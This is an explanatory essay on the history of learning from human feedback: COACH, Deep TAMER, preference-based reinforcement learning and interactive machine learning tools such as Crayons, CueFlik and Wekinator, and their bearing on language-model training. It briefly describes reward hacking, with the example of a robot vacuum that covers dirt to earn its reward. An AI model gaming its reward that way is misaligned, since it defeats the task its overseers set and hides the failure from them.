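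The name COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Actor-critic algorithms normally have to estimate the advantage from experience. COACH uses the trainer's signal f in its place, so the rule for changing the policy's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The action becomes more likely if f is +1 and less likely if f is −1, and nothing changes if f is 0. In a simple policy that keeps one score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities, praise raises the score of the chosen action by α × (1 − its probability). The score rises by 0.5α for an action the policy takes half the time, and by 0.05α for one it takes 95% of the time.

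When the agent acts quickly, COACH applies each feedback signal to what the agent was doing a fixed, short time earlier. It can also apply part of the signal, in decreasing amounts, to the actions before that. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep neural networks, the original team used a delay of 6 time steps, or 0.2 seconds. The extension worked with a delay of just over a second.

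MacGlashan's team first compared COACH with other methods on a simple problem with simulated feedback, then used it to teach five behaviors to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They also proved that if people's feedback follows the advantage, COACH settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined what happens when feedback doesn't follow the advantage. Michael Littman was an author of both papers.

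Shah and colleagues considered three kinds of trainer. The first rewards each step for its immediate benefit, the second says whether each action was right or wrong, and the third gives the action's advantage. COACH can settle on a poor policy with the first two because it does not discount the future. In their example, going left is worth about 14 and going right about 10 if the future counts in full, but left is worth only about 4 if the future hardly counts. COACH goes left in both cases. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, TAMER failed with the trainer who rewarded immediate benefit and did well with the one who said right or wrong. It had difficulty with the advantage, although they mention other experiments in which it coped. They proposed a modified COACH that converges for all three trainers. They also cite behavioral evidence that people do not typically reward immediate benefit, which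 leaves right-or-wrong signals and the advantage as the realistic candidates, and real trainers may well mix the two.

### Deep TAMER

Until 2017 TAMER had worked only where a programmer could summarize the situation in a short list of numbers. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network that learned from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. In Bowling, the player lines up with the lane, releases the ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins. The highest possible score is 270, and several leading deep RL systems had reached only 35 to 70 after days of training.

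A deep network normally needs far more examples than one person can supply in an afternoon. Warnell's team dealt with this in two ways. Before any human training, they trained part of the network to compress two screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100 numbers and to reconstruct the images from them. This step needed no feedback, only games in which the agent moved at random. Then, during human training, the program stored every signal from the trainer and updated the network from the stored signals every 10 time steps, while a new signal came about every 25. Each signal applied to whatever had happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

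Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practiced training for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 signals. After 7 minutes the agents' average score had passed the trainers' average, and after 15 it had passed a professional game tester's. Six of the nine people trained an agent that bowled better than they did. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same screen images and made no progress. Two deep RL algorithms also failed, whether given 15 minutes or the 50 to 100 million steps that other researchers had used.

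Bowling suits the method unusually well because the programmed reward arrives only after the pins fall, which gives ordinary RL little to learn from, while a person can see immediately whether the player is standing in the right place. Results from one game also don't establish how well the method would work on other tasks. But the experiment did show that a deep network reward model could learn something useful from 15 minutes of one person's feedback.

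Warnell's team posted the Deep TAMER paper in September 2017, about three months after Christiano and colleagues posted their experiment at OpenAI and DeepMind. The paper discusses that work as the closest comparison, so Deep TAMER is not strictly independent of it. The main contrast it draws is that Christiano's method needed about 10 million simulator steps during training, while Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop. But the gap between the papers is short, and every part of Deep TAMER has a source that predates Christiano's paper. The reward model and the spreading of credit come from TAMER, and the networks come from deep RL on Atari games. Three of the team's four members worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the fourth was Peter Stone. This group would probably have combined TAMER with deep networks in 2017 or soon after without prompting from OpenAI.

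### What the researchers wanted

Knox and Stone had practical reasons for training agents this way. They wanted systems that learned from fewer attempts, since a car cannot learn to drive by hitting barriers a thousand times and an investment program cannot learn by losing its firm's money. They also wanted people who could not program to be able to teach machines, and MacGlashan's team likewise wanted such people to be able to customize robots. Knox and Stone recognized that some goals are hard to write down, such as driving fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles, and that the right behavior for a machine that serves people can depend on whom it serves. Safety-motivated researchers later gave the same reason for learning rewards from people, but Knox and Stone raised it as a matter of convenience. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency,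 funded their work, and the Office of Naval Research and the Federal Highway Administration also funded the 2010 experiments.

The field took up the language of AI safety later. A 2021 review by Poole and Lee presented human feedback partly as an answer to misalignment, which it illustrated with Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the world into a paperclip factory. By then, outsiders could no longer easily separate the two lines of work.

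TAMER chooses an action by scoring every option, which is easy for the legal placements of a Tetris piece or the four actions in Bowling, but impossible for all the replies that a language model could write. The obvious adaptation is to use the reward model only to pick the best of several replies. Knox and Stone regarded RL on predicted approval as unnecessary computation, since the agent could simply choose the action with the highest predicted approval. If they had been the first to apply human feedback to language models, they might well have stopped at picking the best reply. The 2010 experiments are the main reason to think that they would have gone on to try RL.

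## Preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns from comparisons

In TAMER and COACH, trainers reacted to what an agent had just done. From about 2010, several research groups, the most active in Germany and France, instead had agents learn from judgments about which of two actions, or two whole stretches of behavior, was better. They called this approach preference-based reinforcement learning. Of all the work before 2017, it came closest to the method developers now use to train language models, since some of its methods learned a reward function from comparisons and then trained a policy on it with RL.

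### Why these researchers gave up numerical rewards

In 2009 Yufan Zhao and colleagues used RL to plan chemotherapy for simulated cancer patients. A strong dose shrinks the tumor but poisons the patient, so the team had to write a reward function that weighed tumor size against the patient's wellness and the risk of death. They set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and the team noticed that these numbers strongly affected the results.

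Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, called the reward of −60 for a patient's death rather arbitrary, and nothing about cancer makes −60 more correct than −30 or −600. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that an infinite penalty breaks standard RL algorithms. Every treatment carries some risk of death, so every treatment would have an expected reward of minus infinity, and the algorithm could not tell a good one from a bad one.

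Wirth and colleagues list other problems with numerical rewards. Designers often want a reward both to define the goal and to guide the system towards it, and the two are hard to balance. A system may also earn the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. If a robot vacuum cleaner gets its reward when its camera detects no dirt, it may cover the dirt up. On reward hacking, Wirth and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The field's main papers from 2012 had argued from practical difficulties instead.

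People can compare two outcomes without giving either a numerical value. In soccer, a corner kick is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how many points. Chess commentators mark moves with symbols from ?? (a blunder) to !! (an excellent move). A reader can tell that a move marked ! is better than one marked ?, but not how much more often it wins. Fürnkranz and colleagues pointed out that programs using RL to evaluate chess positions had learned only from self-play and had not used these human judgments.

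The idea that people compare more easily than they score was mostly an assumption. A rating contains more information than a comparison if people can give ratings reliably, but Wirth and colleagues thought it unclear whether they can. Christian Daniel and colleagues, who worked on robot grasping, still based their 2014 method on numerical ratings of whole trajectories.

### Learning which action is better in each state

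Fürnkranz and colleagues had their program learn a ranking of the available actions for each state, as follows:

1. The program starts with a random policy and draws a sample of states. In the cancer problem, a state is a tumor size and a level of toxicity.
2. In each state it tries every action in simulation. After that one action, the current policy makes all further choices. The program repeats each trial several times because the outcome varies.
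3. It compares the resulting trajectories for each pair of actions. If one action does significantly better, the program records it as preferred in that state.
4. It trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions, which predicts from the state which of the two is better. Four actions make six pairs.
5. The new policy lets the classifiers vote and takes the action with the most votes. The program then returns to step 2, and stops when the policy no longer changes much or after ten rounds.

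They first tested this on two standard problems, Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Here they kept the usual programmed rewards and derived the preferences from them, so that they could compare their program with an older one that learned only the best action in each state. The older program discarded a state unless one action clearly beat all the others. With many similar actions that seldom happens, but some pair of actions usually still differs. The table gives the average share of sampled states from which each program could learn something:

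| Actions available | Pole, best action only | Pole, all pairs | Mountain Car, best action only | Mountain Car, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 32% | 45% |
| 5 | 40% | 76% | 23% | 51% |
| 9 | 27% | 78% | 15% | 54% |

The program that used all pairs also found a good policy more often, and its lead grew with the number of actions. Comparisons therefore had an advantage even when a numerical reward was available.

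The cancer experiment used no numerical reward. In Zhao's simulation, if a patient begins with a tumor of size 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a month on the maximum dose shrinks the tumor to about 0.98 and raises toxicity to 1.25. A month on the lowest dose lets the tumor grow to about 2.06, while toxicity falls to 0.17. The simulated death rate depends on the sum of tumor size and toxicity, which is the same in both cases, so it does not settle which dose is better either.

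Fürnkranz and colleagues used a rule to compare treatments. A treatment the patient survives is better than one that ends in death, and two treatments that both end in death are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if its highest toxicity during the six months and its final tumor size are both no greater than the other's. Otherwise the program records no preference.

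Training used 1,000 simulated patients and four possible doses. For each pair of doses, the program compared ten pairs of trajectories, or 60 comparisons per state. Even with one state per patient, that would be 60,000 comparisons in every round. The rule made all of them, because no doctor could make that many. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than any fixed dose or random dosing.

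The experiment removed the penalty of −60, but the trade-off between tumor size and toxicity remained. The policy has to prescribe some dose even where the rule prefers neither option, and its choice there depends on how the classifiers generalize from other cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues were still working on the chess annotations. Their method generated its own comparisons by simulation, whereas the annotations were a fixed collection of opinions about other people's games.

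### Learning a score for whole trajectories

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag wanted to train swarms of robots. A swarm's desired behavior is collective, so an expert can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do. But the expert can watch the robots and say whether they are improving. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presents a method that uses these judgments and tests it on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

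The method repeats three steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether the demonstration is better than the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and uses it to find a new policy. The model scores each trajectory with a weighted sum of numbers describing that trajectory. A program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each trajectory by the share of time the robot had spent in each cluster, so Akrour's team did not have to choose these numbers by hand.

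To see how a comparison changes such a score, it helps to use a simpler rule from another group. Ashesh Jain and colleagues taught simulated robot arms to do household tasks, such as moving a glass of water near a laptop. After each comparison their program changed the weights like this:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the preferred trajectory − features of the other)

where α is the step size. Suppose that two features describe each movement: the share of time that the glass is above the laptop, and the share of time that it is upright. In trajectory A these are 0.1 and 0.9, and in trajectory B they are 0.6 and 0.7. Both weights start at zero, so both trajectories score zero. A person prefers A. With α = 1, the weights become

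- laptop: 0 + (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.5
- upright: 0 + (0.9 − 0.7) = +0.2

A now scores −0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.13, and B scores −0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.16. The program can also score movements that nobody has judged. A movement that never passes over the laptop but holds the glass upright only half the time scores 0.10, well above B, although it would spill water on the floor. The program could not tell from one comparison which of the two differences mattered more to the person. If the person then says that B is better than the spilling movement, the weights change to +0.1 and +0.4. These weights put all three trajectories in the right order, but they also give a small bonus for holding water over a laptop. The program would need further comparisons to remove that bonus.

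Many methods of this kind differ mainly in how far an answer moves the weights. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the program multiplies each step by the probability it gave the opposite answer, so an answer it had confidently predicted changes the weights little. Akrour's team looked for the smallest weights that scored each preferred trajectory at least one point above the other, with a penalty for every shortfall.

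The program scored the robot's behavior rather than the internal numbers of the neural network that controlled it. A score based on those numbers was hard to learn, because a tiny change in them could make the robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and end up somewhere else. The program searched for better networks by making random changes and keeping the changes that led to higher-scoring behavior.

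### Choosing the next question

Each comparison takes up an expert's time, so it matters which trajectory the robot shows next. In 2011, Akrour's team chose the policy that best combined a high score with difference from everything the expert had already seen. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced this with a criterion called the expected utility of selection.

Suppose that two sets of weights fit the expert's answers equally well, and the best trajectory so far scores 5 under both. Trajectory X would score 5.5 under both, while trajectory Y would score 9 under one and 2 under the other, so X and Y have the same average. But if the expert dislikes Y, the robot can keep the old trajectory, which scores 5. The trajectory kept after the expert's answer has an expected score of (9 + 5) / 2 = 7 if the robot shows Y and 5.5 if it shows X, so the robot should show Y. The criterion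 favors behavior that might be much better over behavior that is certain to be slightly better.

Averaging over all possible weights would take too long, so the program fitted the weights twice for each candidate trajectory, once as if the expert had preferred it and once as if the expert had rejected it, and combined the results.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and a 12-month version of the cancer problem. They compared it with inverse RL, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration. Inverse RL found the best policy after two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on Mountain Car. APRIL matched it after 15 comparisons on both problems, without an expert demonstration. A general-purpose search method did not match inverse RL on either problem in the time allowed. These results, averaged over 101 runs, suggest that a couple of dozen yes-or-no answers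 can be enough for a small task.

The expert in these runs was a program, so it did not tire and its preferences stayed consistent. In the cancer problem it preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity at the end, which made a unit of tumor exactly as bad as a unit of toxicity. This gave APRIL a clear answer to every question, whereas Fürnkranz and colleagues had designed their rule to avoid weighing tumor size against toxicity.

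Akrour's team later worked with people. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, described a person training an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, by choosing among the behaviors it demonstrated. *Programming by Feedback*, published in 2014 by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, allowed for users with limited competence. In its model, a person always picks the better trajectory if the two scores differ by more than some threshold. Within the threshold, the probability of a correct answer rises in a straight line from 50% for equal scores to 100% at the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 2 and a difference of 1, the probability is (2 + 1) / 4 = 75%. Because the user's threshold is unknown, the program averages over a range of possible values. The paper reported, as a proof of principle, that the method needed only a handful of interactions.

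### Inferring the policy that a judge has in mind

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected that the French method needed long demonstrations, because a short one does not show how a robot spends its time overall. They thought people would find short clips easier to judge. Their program shows an expert two clips that begin in the same state, and the expert says which is closer to the desired behavior.

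They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. The distance between two clips is the sum of the differences between their situations and actions at each step. The probability that the expert prefers clip A is then

P(A preferred) = Φ((distance of B from the target − distance of A from the target) / σ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and σ says how error-prone the expert is. If A is 1 unit from the target, B is 2 units away and σ is 1, the expert prefers A with a probability of 84%. The bell curve makes this a close relative of Thurstone's model.

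The target policy is unknown, so the program assigns a probability to every possible policy. It starts by giving higher probabilities to policies with small parameters. Each answer then raises the probability of policies that behave like the preferred clip and lowers that of policies that behave like the other one. No formula gives the updated probabilities exactly, so the program draws a large sample of policies, in which more probable ones appear more often, and uses the most probable policy in the sample.

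Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which clips to show the expert. With query by disagreement, the program draws two policies from its current distribution over policies and runs both from the same state. If they behave differently enough, it shows the expert the clips. With expected belief change, it generates many pairs of clips, estimates how much the expert's answer to each would change the distribution, and picks the pair with the largest expected change. The second method takes about ten times as much computing.

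They tested the method on four simulated problems, again without human judges. A program answered the queries using a nearly optimal policy that the team had designed by hand. In Mountain Car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Random queries did badly there because many policies behave almost identically, so the two clips often looked alike. For the acrobot, a two-link robot that must swing up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough and careful selection could add little. In the bicycle-balancing problem, all the ways of choosing queries did about equally well. The clips lasted a few seconds and started from nearly upright positions, so even a random pair usually showed which policy was worse.

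The simulated expert measured distances and made errors exactly as the learning method assumed, so the experiments could not show whether real people judge clips this way. Wirth and colleagues also noted that in many domains, defining a meaningful distance between two trajectories is hard and takes a lot of expert knowledge. Defining one between two poems would be harder still. The method also produces a policy but no reward function, so it cannot be used to score a different system's work.

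### Robots with human judges

Human judges were best suited to tasks where the goal was the person's own experience. In 2015 Andras Kupcsik and colleagues trained a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting still or running past. Nobody has a formula for a comfortable handover, but the person taking the bottle can tell whether it was comfortable. The receiver compared handovers and could also rate them from 1 to 10. The program learned from this feedback to predict a score directly from the controller's settings, so it could evaluate new settings without moving the arm.

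Averaged over five trials, the handovers improved steadily and leveled off after about 80 policy updates. Mixing ratings with comparisons seemed to work better than either alone, which is evidence against the view that comparisons are the better kind of feedback. But Wirth and colleagues wanted more experiments with people before drawing conclusions. They also complained that Kupcsik's team had left unclear how many comparisons the robot used and how far its policy was from the best possible one.

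Jain's team let users correct the robot's movement as well as choose between options. The program treated the corrected version as preferred to the original.

### A learned reward and RL by 2016

The methods so far all bypass ordinary RL. Fürnkranz's program ranks actions, APRIL's scores whole trajectories, and Wilson's infers a policy directly. Another option is to learn a reward for each step, so that the rewards along a trajectory add up to its score. Any standard RL algorithm can then train the policy.

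Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this without a model of the environment, that is, without a program that predicts what each action will lead to. Fürnkranz's and Wilson's methods both needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, which is rarely available for a robot in a real room. The 2016 method worked in a loop:

1. The current policy acts and produces several trajectories.
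2. The program picks the one with the highest expected total reward and asks the expert to compare it with the best trajectory so far.
3. It updates its estimate of the reward function to fit the answer.
4. It improves the policy with one round of RL against the estimated reward, and returns to step 1.

The RL algorithm in step 4 was relative entropy policy search, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also limits drift in language models. The purpose here was slightly different, because the limit applied to each step and the policy could still change a lot over many steps. Wirth and colleagues reported that the method learned to control continuous actions, such as how hard to push, from a small number of preferences.

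This loop combines a reward function learned from human-style comparisons, RL against that function, and a limit on how much the policy can change. It appeared a year before the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and its developers' stated aim was to spare people the work of writing reward functions. It is therefore good evidence that someone without a safety motive would have combined a reward model with RL, although neither its policy nor its reward model could handle text.

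### The field in 2017

In December 2017, Wirth, Akrour and two others published a survey that brought together members of the French and German groups. They had submitted it a year earlier, before Christiano's paper appeared, and added that paper during revision. The community was small and had not yet settled its terms. Wirth and Fürnkranz had written in a 2013 version of the survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that it was unclear what exactly preference learning was and how it related to other kinds of RL.

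The survey's overview lists 15 approaches. Eleven learned from comparisons of trajectories. Wirth and colleagues thought these were the easiest comparisons for a person to make, since the person sees the whole outcome and does not have to predict where an action will lead. The algorithm, however, has to work out which part of the trajectory led to the preference. A partly different set of eleven learned a numerical score. Where the score was a sum of rewards, later rewards counted in full, because the expert should not have to think about discounting.

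Wirth and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Most methods that learned a score relied on a fixed list of features that the user had to supply, which they noted moved the problem to the user instead of solving it. A programmer who decides that time above the laptop is a relevant feature has already done much of the work of writing a reward function. Few methods could learn scores more complex than weighted sums of features. Searching directly for a good policy usually worked only with fewer than about a hundred parameters, while even GPT-2 had more than a hundred million.

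Many algorithms also treated a person's answer as if it were as easy to get as another run of the simulator. Some required a judgment on every possible pair of trajectories. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could compare trajectories with different starting points, since a person might prefer one for its easy start and not for good behavior. This restriction would have mattered little for text, because raters can compare two replies to the same prompt.

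Most practical applications were in robotics and board games. Few involved text, although another group had begun to apply related methods to translation by 2016. Christiano's team used a deep neural network to learn rewards without hand-made features, which Wirth and colleagues regarded as a great improvement in scale that required many comparisons. Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning had mostly tried to use as few comparisons as possible. Their tasks were small enough to make this feasible, so they had little reason to collect tens of thousands of judgments.

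*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews later methods that scale better. Later theorists have proved bounds on how many comparisons such methods need. The B-Pref benchmark (2021) tests them with simulated judges that make mistakes and skip questions.

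## Crayons, CueFlik and Wekinator, in which users correct a learner

Most experiments in preference-based RL simulated the human judge with a program, whereas researchers in human-computer interaction observed real people using learning systems. From the early 2000s, some of these researchers worked on interactive machine learning, in which a user looks at what a model has learned, corrects it and sees the effect at once.

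*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts interactive machine learning with an ordinary project in which machine learning specialists clustered protein structures for a group of biochemists. At each meeting the biochemists raised objections, for example that a cluster was too small, and the specialists adjusted their settings and prepared new clusters for the next meeting. In interactive machine learning, the model changes as soon as the user responds, and each change is small and affects only one aspect of the model. The user also has to be teaching on purpose, so the definition excludes websites that adapt to people's clicks without their knowledge.

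Amershi and colleagues credit Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction in 2003. *Interactive machine learning* (2001) had already used it for tools that let people build their own classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories.

### Painting on photographs

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) presented Crayons, a tool that helps interface designers make programs people control through a camera, for instance by moving a hand. Such a program needs a classifier that identifies which pixels show the hand, and writing one could take an expert weeks. With Crayons, the designer takes a photograph and paints a few strokes over the hand in one color and a few over the background in another. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and tints the whole photograph to show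 its guesses. The designer paints over the mistakes, and Crayons trains again.

Fails and Olsen thought that each round of training should take no more than about three seconds, even with 200,000 painted pixels. They rejected neural networks as far too slow and used a decision tree, which classifies a pixel by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the area around it is redder than some threshold. About 175 numbers described each pixel, including its own color and the colors of areas up to 27 pixels wide.

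A standard algorithm builds such a tree by trying every threshold for every number and keeping the question that best separates the categories. It then does the same within each of the two groups. Crayons tried only thresholds in the middle 20% of each number's values, so each question split the pixels into roughly equal groups and the tree stayed shallow. With exactly equal groups, 18 questions in a row would be enough to tell 200,000 pixels apart, since 2¹⁸ is 262,144. Fails and Olsen accepted a somewhat weaker learner because the designer could correct it sooner.

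They tested Crayons on four problems they had previously solved by programming. Five people with brief training painted until the classifier agreed with hand-made labels on 98% of the pixels. This took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average for skin, 2 minutes 30 seconds for paper cards on a table, about a minute for a robot car and 39 seconds for a laser spot. The slowest attempt took seven minutes.

The 98% was agreement on the photographs that people had trained on, so it does not show how the classifiers would do on new ones. It may also have been an easy target for the laser, whose spot probably covers fewer than 1,536 pixels, or 2% of a 320-by-240 image. A classifier that labeled everything as background could then have passed. The findings about users were more useful. Those who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who painted a lot before looking,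 and trying to outguess the learner slowed people down.

### Ranking pictures by example

Because a keyword gives little information about what a picture looks like, a web search for "mountain" in 2008 returned a movie poster and a dog as well as scenic views. *CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) described a program for sorting such results by example. A user dragged a few scenic pictures into a panel, checked the new ranking, and added pictures for the program to favor or reject until the ranking looked right. The user could then apply the learned rule to a search for "water".

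CueFlik scored each picture by its distance from the user's examples:

score = 1 − (distance to nearest good example) / (distance to nearest good example + distance to nearest bad example)

A picture at a distance of 1 from a good example and 3 from a bad one scores 0.75, and a picture equally far from both scores 0.5. CueFlik measured distance in several ways, including color, edges, texture and overall shape, and learned how much weight to give each. It looked for weights that brought pictures with the same label close together while keeping the whole set spread out. If the good examples have only their mostly yellow color in common, and the bad ones are not yellow, color gets most of the weight. Like TAMER, CueFlik turned one person's judgments into a function that could score things the person had not seen, but it only reordered existing pictures.

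Twelve people tried six versions of CueFlik. For each trial they received a printed sheet of ten target pictures, such as product photos from a search for "stereo", and had two and a half minutes to build a rule that would rank such pictures highly. CueFlik hid the targets from the search results, and Fogarty and colleagues measured how far the targets rose among about 1,000 pictures. Three versions showed the complete ranking and three showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. People who saw only the best and worst matches built better rules from fewer examples and in less time, though the difference in quality was only just statistically significant.

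Fogarty and colleagues suspected that the complete ranking drew people's attention to the borderline pictures in the middle. People kept adding these as examples, and the program may have learned the wrong things from them. Four of the six versions also offered the pictures CueFlik was most uncertain about, because labels for these should in theory be the most informative, but this did not lead to better rules. Akrour's and Wilson's groups chose their questions on a similar theory. It can still work with people if the interface is good. According to Amershi and colleagues, a 2009 version that gave users an overview of the results along with informative examples did better than showing the best and worst matches.

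Another version, in 2010, let people undo their labels and return to earlier rules. People built better rules in the same time with these features, and one participant said that working without them was "a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key".

### Instruments trained by playing them

With the Wekinator, a musician makes a gesture in front of a webcam or on a sensor, tells the program which sound should go with it, and repeats this for a few more gestures. After a few seconds of training, the musician plays and listens to the result, then adds or deletes examples. For instruments whose sound changes continuously, a small neural network works out sounds for gestures between the examples. The Wekinator also offers several standard classifiers for sorting gestures into categories.

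In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied how people decide whether a model is good. They observed seven composers over ten weekly meetings, 21 students on a course assignment, and a professional cellist whose bow contained motion sensors. The standard test is cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the examples, trains on the rest and checks the predictions on those held back. The composers never used it, and the students used it about once per task but tried the model out by playing almost five times.

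The cellist built eight classifiers to recognize things such as the direction of the bow, and rated each new version from 1 to 10. Six of the classifiers went through at least three versions. For four of these, her ratings were negatively correlated with the cross-validation scores (between −0.44 and −0.74). One player rating about three versions of each classifier is thin evidence, but Fiebrink and colleagues could see a reason for the mismatch. In one case she had mislabeled every example of one category. The classifier learned the wrong labels easily and predicted them accurately, so it scored well but was useless. A reward model for a language model can fail in the same way if it accurately predicts the choices of raters who have misunderstood what they are supposed to judge.

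Users also changed their minds about what they wanted. Twelve students switched to different gestures after their first attempts failed or the model did something unexpectedly useful. Some composers added examples to make an instrument more complicated, because they valued sounds they could not predict. The cellist found that the program kept confusing two of her bow strokes, decided that her technique was at fault and improved it. Wilson's method, by contrast, assumed that the judge had a target policy in mind from the start.

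The students gave the software high marks, including 4.6 out of 5 for whether the models had learned what they wanted. But the Wekinator's developers asked the questions as part of a graded assignment, and there was no control group.

### Breeding pictures

Users of Crayons, CueFlik and the Wekinator supplied labeled examples. In interactive evolution, the user instead picks which of the computer's outputs to keep, much as a dog breeder picks which dogs to breed. Richard Dawkins described the idea in 1986, and others later used it for images, police sketches of faces and improvised jazz.

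Secretan, Beato and colleagues first presented the website Picbreeder in 2008 and reported on it again in *Picbreeder* (2011). The site shows a user 15 images. The user selects the appealing ones, and the program combines and mutates them to produce the next 15. A small network of mathematical functions generates each image by calculating every pixel's color from its position and its distance from the center. Some functions, such as sine waves, produce repetition, while others produce symmetry. Mutations change the strength of connections and can add new functions, so images become more complex over time.

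The choice of generator matters because users can select only from what it produces. A program that picks the color of each pixel at random produces only noise, and nobody could breed a landscape from it. Random networks of functions produce orderly patterns, but nothing recognizable. Training on existing writing solved the equivalent problem for language models, whereas Picbreeder's users had to reach recognizable images through their choices alone.

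A typical user of interactive evolution gives up after 10 to 20 generations, so Picbreeder let people continue from any image that someone else had published. One user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from scratch, and another user started from that image and bred a different landscape in 14. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations. As with Cobot, a small group of users did most of the work, and most visitors showed little interest.

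Letting users follow their own preferences also avoided the problem of combining their tastes. A rival site, the Living Image Project, created a new generation after every 300 votes and completed only 25 generations in 14 months. Its users had no way to coordinate their conflicting choices, and Secretan and colleagues warn that averaging such choices can produce an image that pleases nobody.

Picbreeder had no model of its users' taste, so evolution stopped whenever they did. Secretan and colleagues mention a 2006 system by Szumlanski and colleagues that tried to avoid this and spare users the tedium of voting. It turned people's votes into a score and used an evolutionary algorithm to breed interactive story characters with high scores. The system used evolution instead of RL, and it aimed at a single result that would satisfy the combined votes, not a generator that could respond to new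 requests.

### How people behave as teachers

Amershi and colleagues gathered studies of people teaching machines, including robots and RL agents. People did not like being treated as a source of labels. In a 2010 experiment, a robot that constantly asked its teacher questions learned faster than one that waited for examples, but the teachers found it annoying and some reported that they "turn their brain off". When the robot asked only some of the time, it learned as fast and people liked it better. They preferred to decide when it could ask.

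Users also wanted to tell a learner more than whether it was right or wrong. In 2007 Simone Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of a program that sorted email, with explanations of its mistakes, and invited any response. In about 500 comments, people suggested different clues for the program to use and said which should count for more. In another study, people taught a simulated drone without knowing that its responses came from a human. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally gave feedback after teaching in some other way. Developers of language models later settled on a similar order, training first on written answers and then on comparisons.

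People praise more than they criticize, as Thomaz and Breazeal noticed in Sophie's Kitchen, and this can ruin the training of an agent that plans ahead. Suppose a trainer is teaching a simulated frog to reach water and gives it 0.2 for most steps and 1 for arriving, which ends the exercise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a frog that collects 0.2 forever earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, twice the reward for arriving, so it does better to stay out of the water. Knox and Stone found in 2012 that many agents avoided their goal for this reason, which helped to justify TAMER's use of immediate approval alone. A year later they published an algorithm that could successfully take later human rewards into account.

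The way a system asks also affects the answers. Stephanie Rosenthal and Anind Dey found that people labeled emails and recordings of activities most accurately when the system showed enough context and its own guess, but did not show how uncertain it was. Those labels had a right answer to check against, but when a rater judges which of two replies is better, showing a model's guess could pull the rater towards it. On the film site MovieLens, users rated more films if the site told them how their ratings would help others, and more still if those others shared their tastes.

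Giving people more control over a learner did not always help. When people could ask a text classifier why it had made a decision and adjust its reasoning, most improved its accuracy, but all ran into difficulties. They struggled to choose among thousands of words and to understand why changing one word's importance affected seemingly unrelated texts.

### What could carry over to language models

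Language model developers could learn a lot from this research about how to present outputs to people and what to expect from them as teachers, but it offered fewer of the methods they needed. Most of the systems sorted or ranked things that already existed, few used RL, and none trained a general text generator. A model usually learned from one person for that person's own use, so nobody needed to collect judgments from thousands of people or write instructions to keep those judgments consistent.

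The quick cycle that defined the field is the hardest part to transfer to large language models. Crayons could show the effect of a correction within seconds because its learner was tiny. A developer who trains a large language model first collects thousands of comparisons, and the raters do not see what their answers changed. These raters are closer to paid labelers. Amershi and colleagues note that active learning's constant questions had worked well for that group.

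The main purpose of this work was to let people without machine learning expertise build systems for themselves, and concern about advanced AI did not drive it. Some researchers in the field, including Donald Norman in 1994, did write about safety, but they meant protecting users from unwanted actions by the software.

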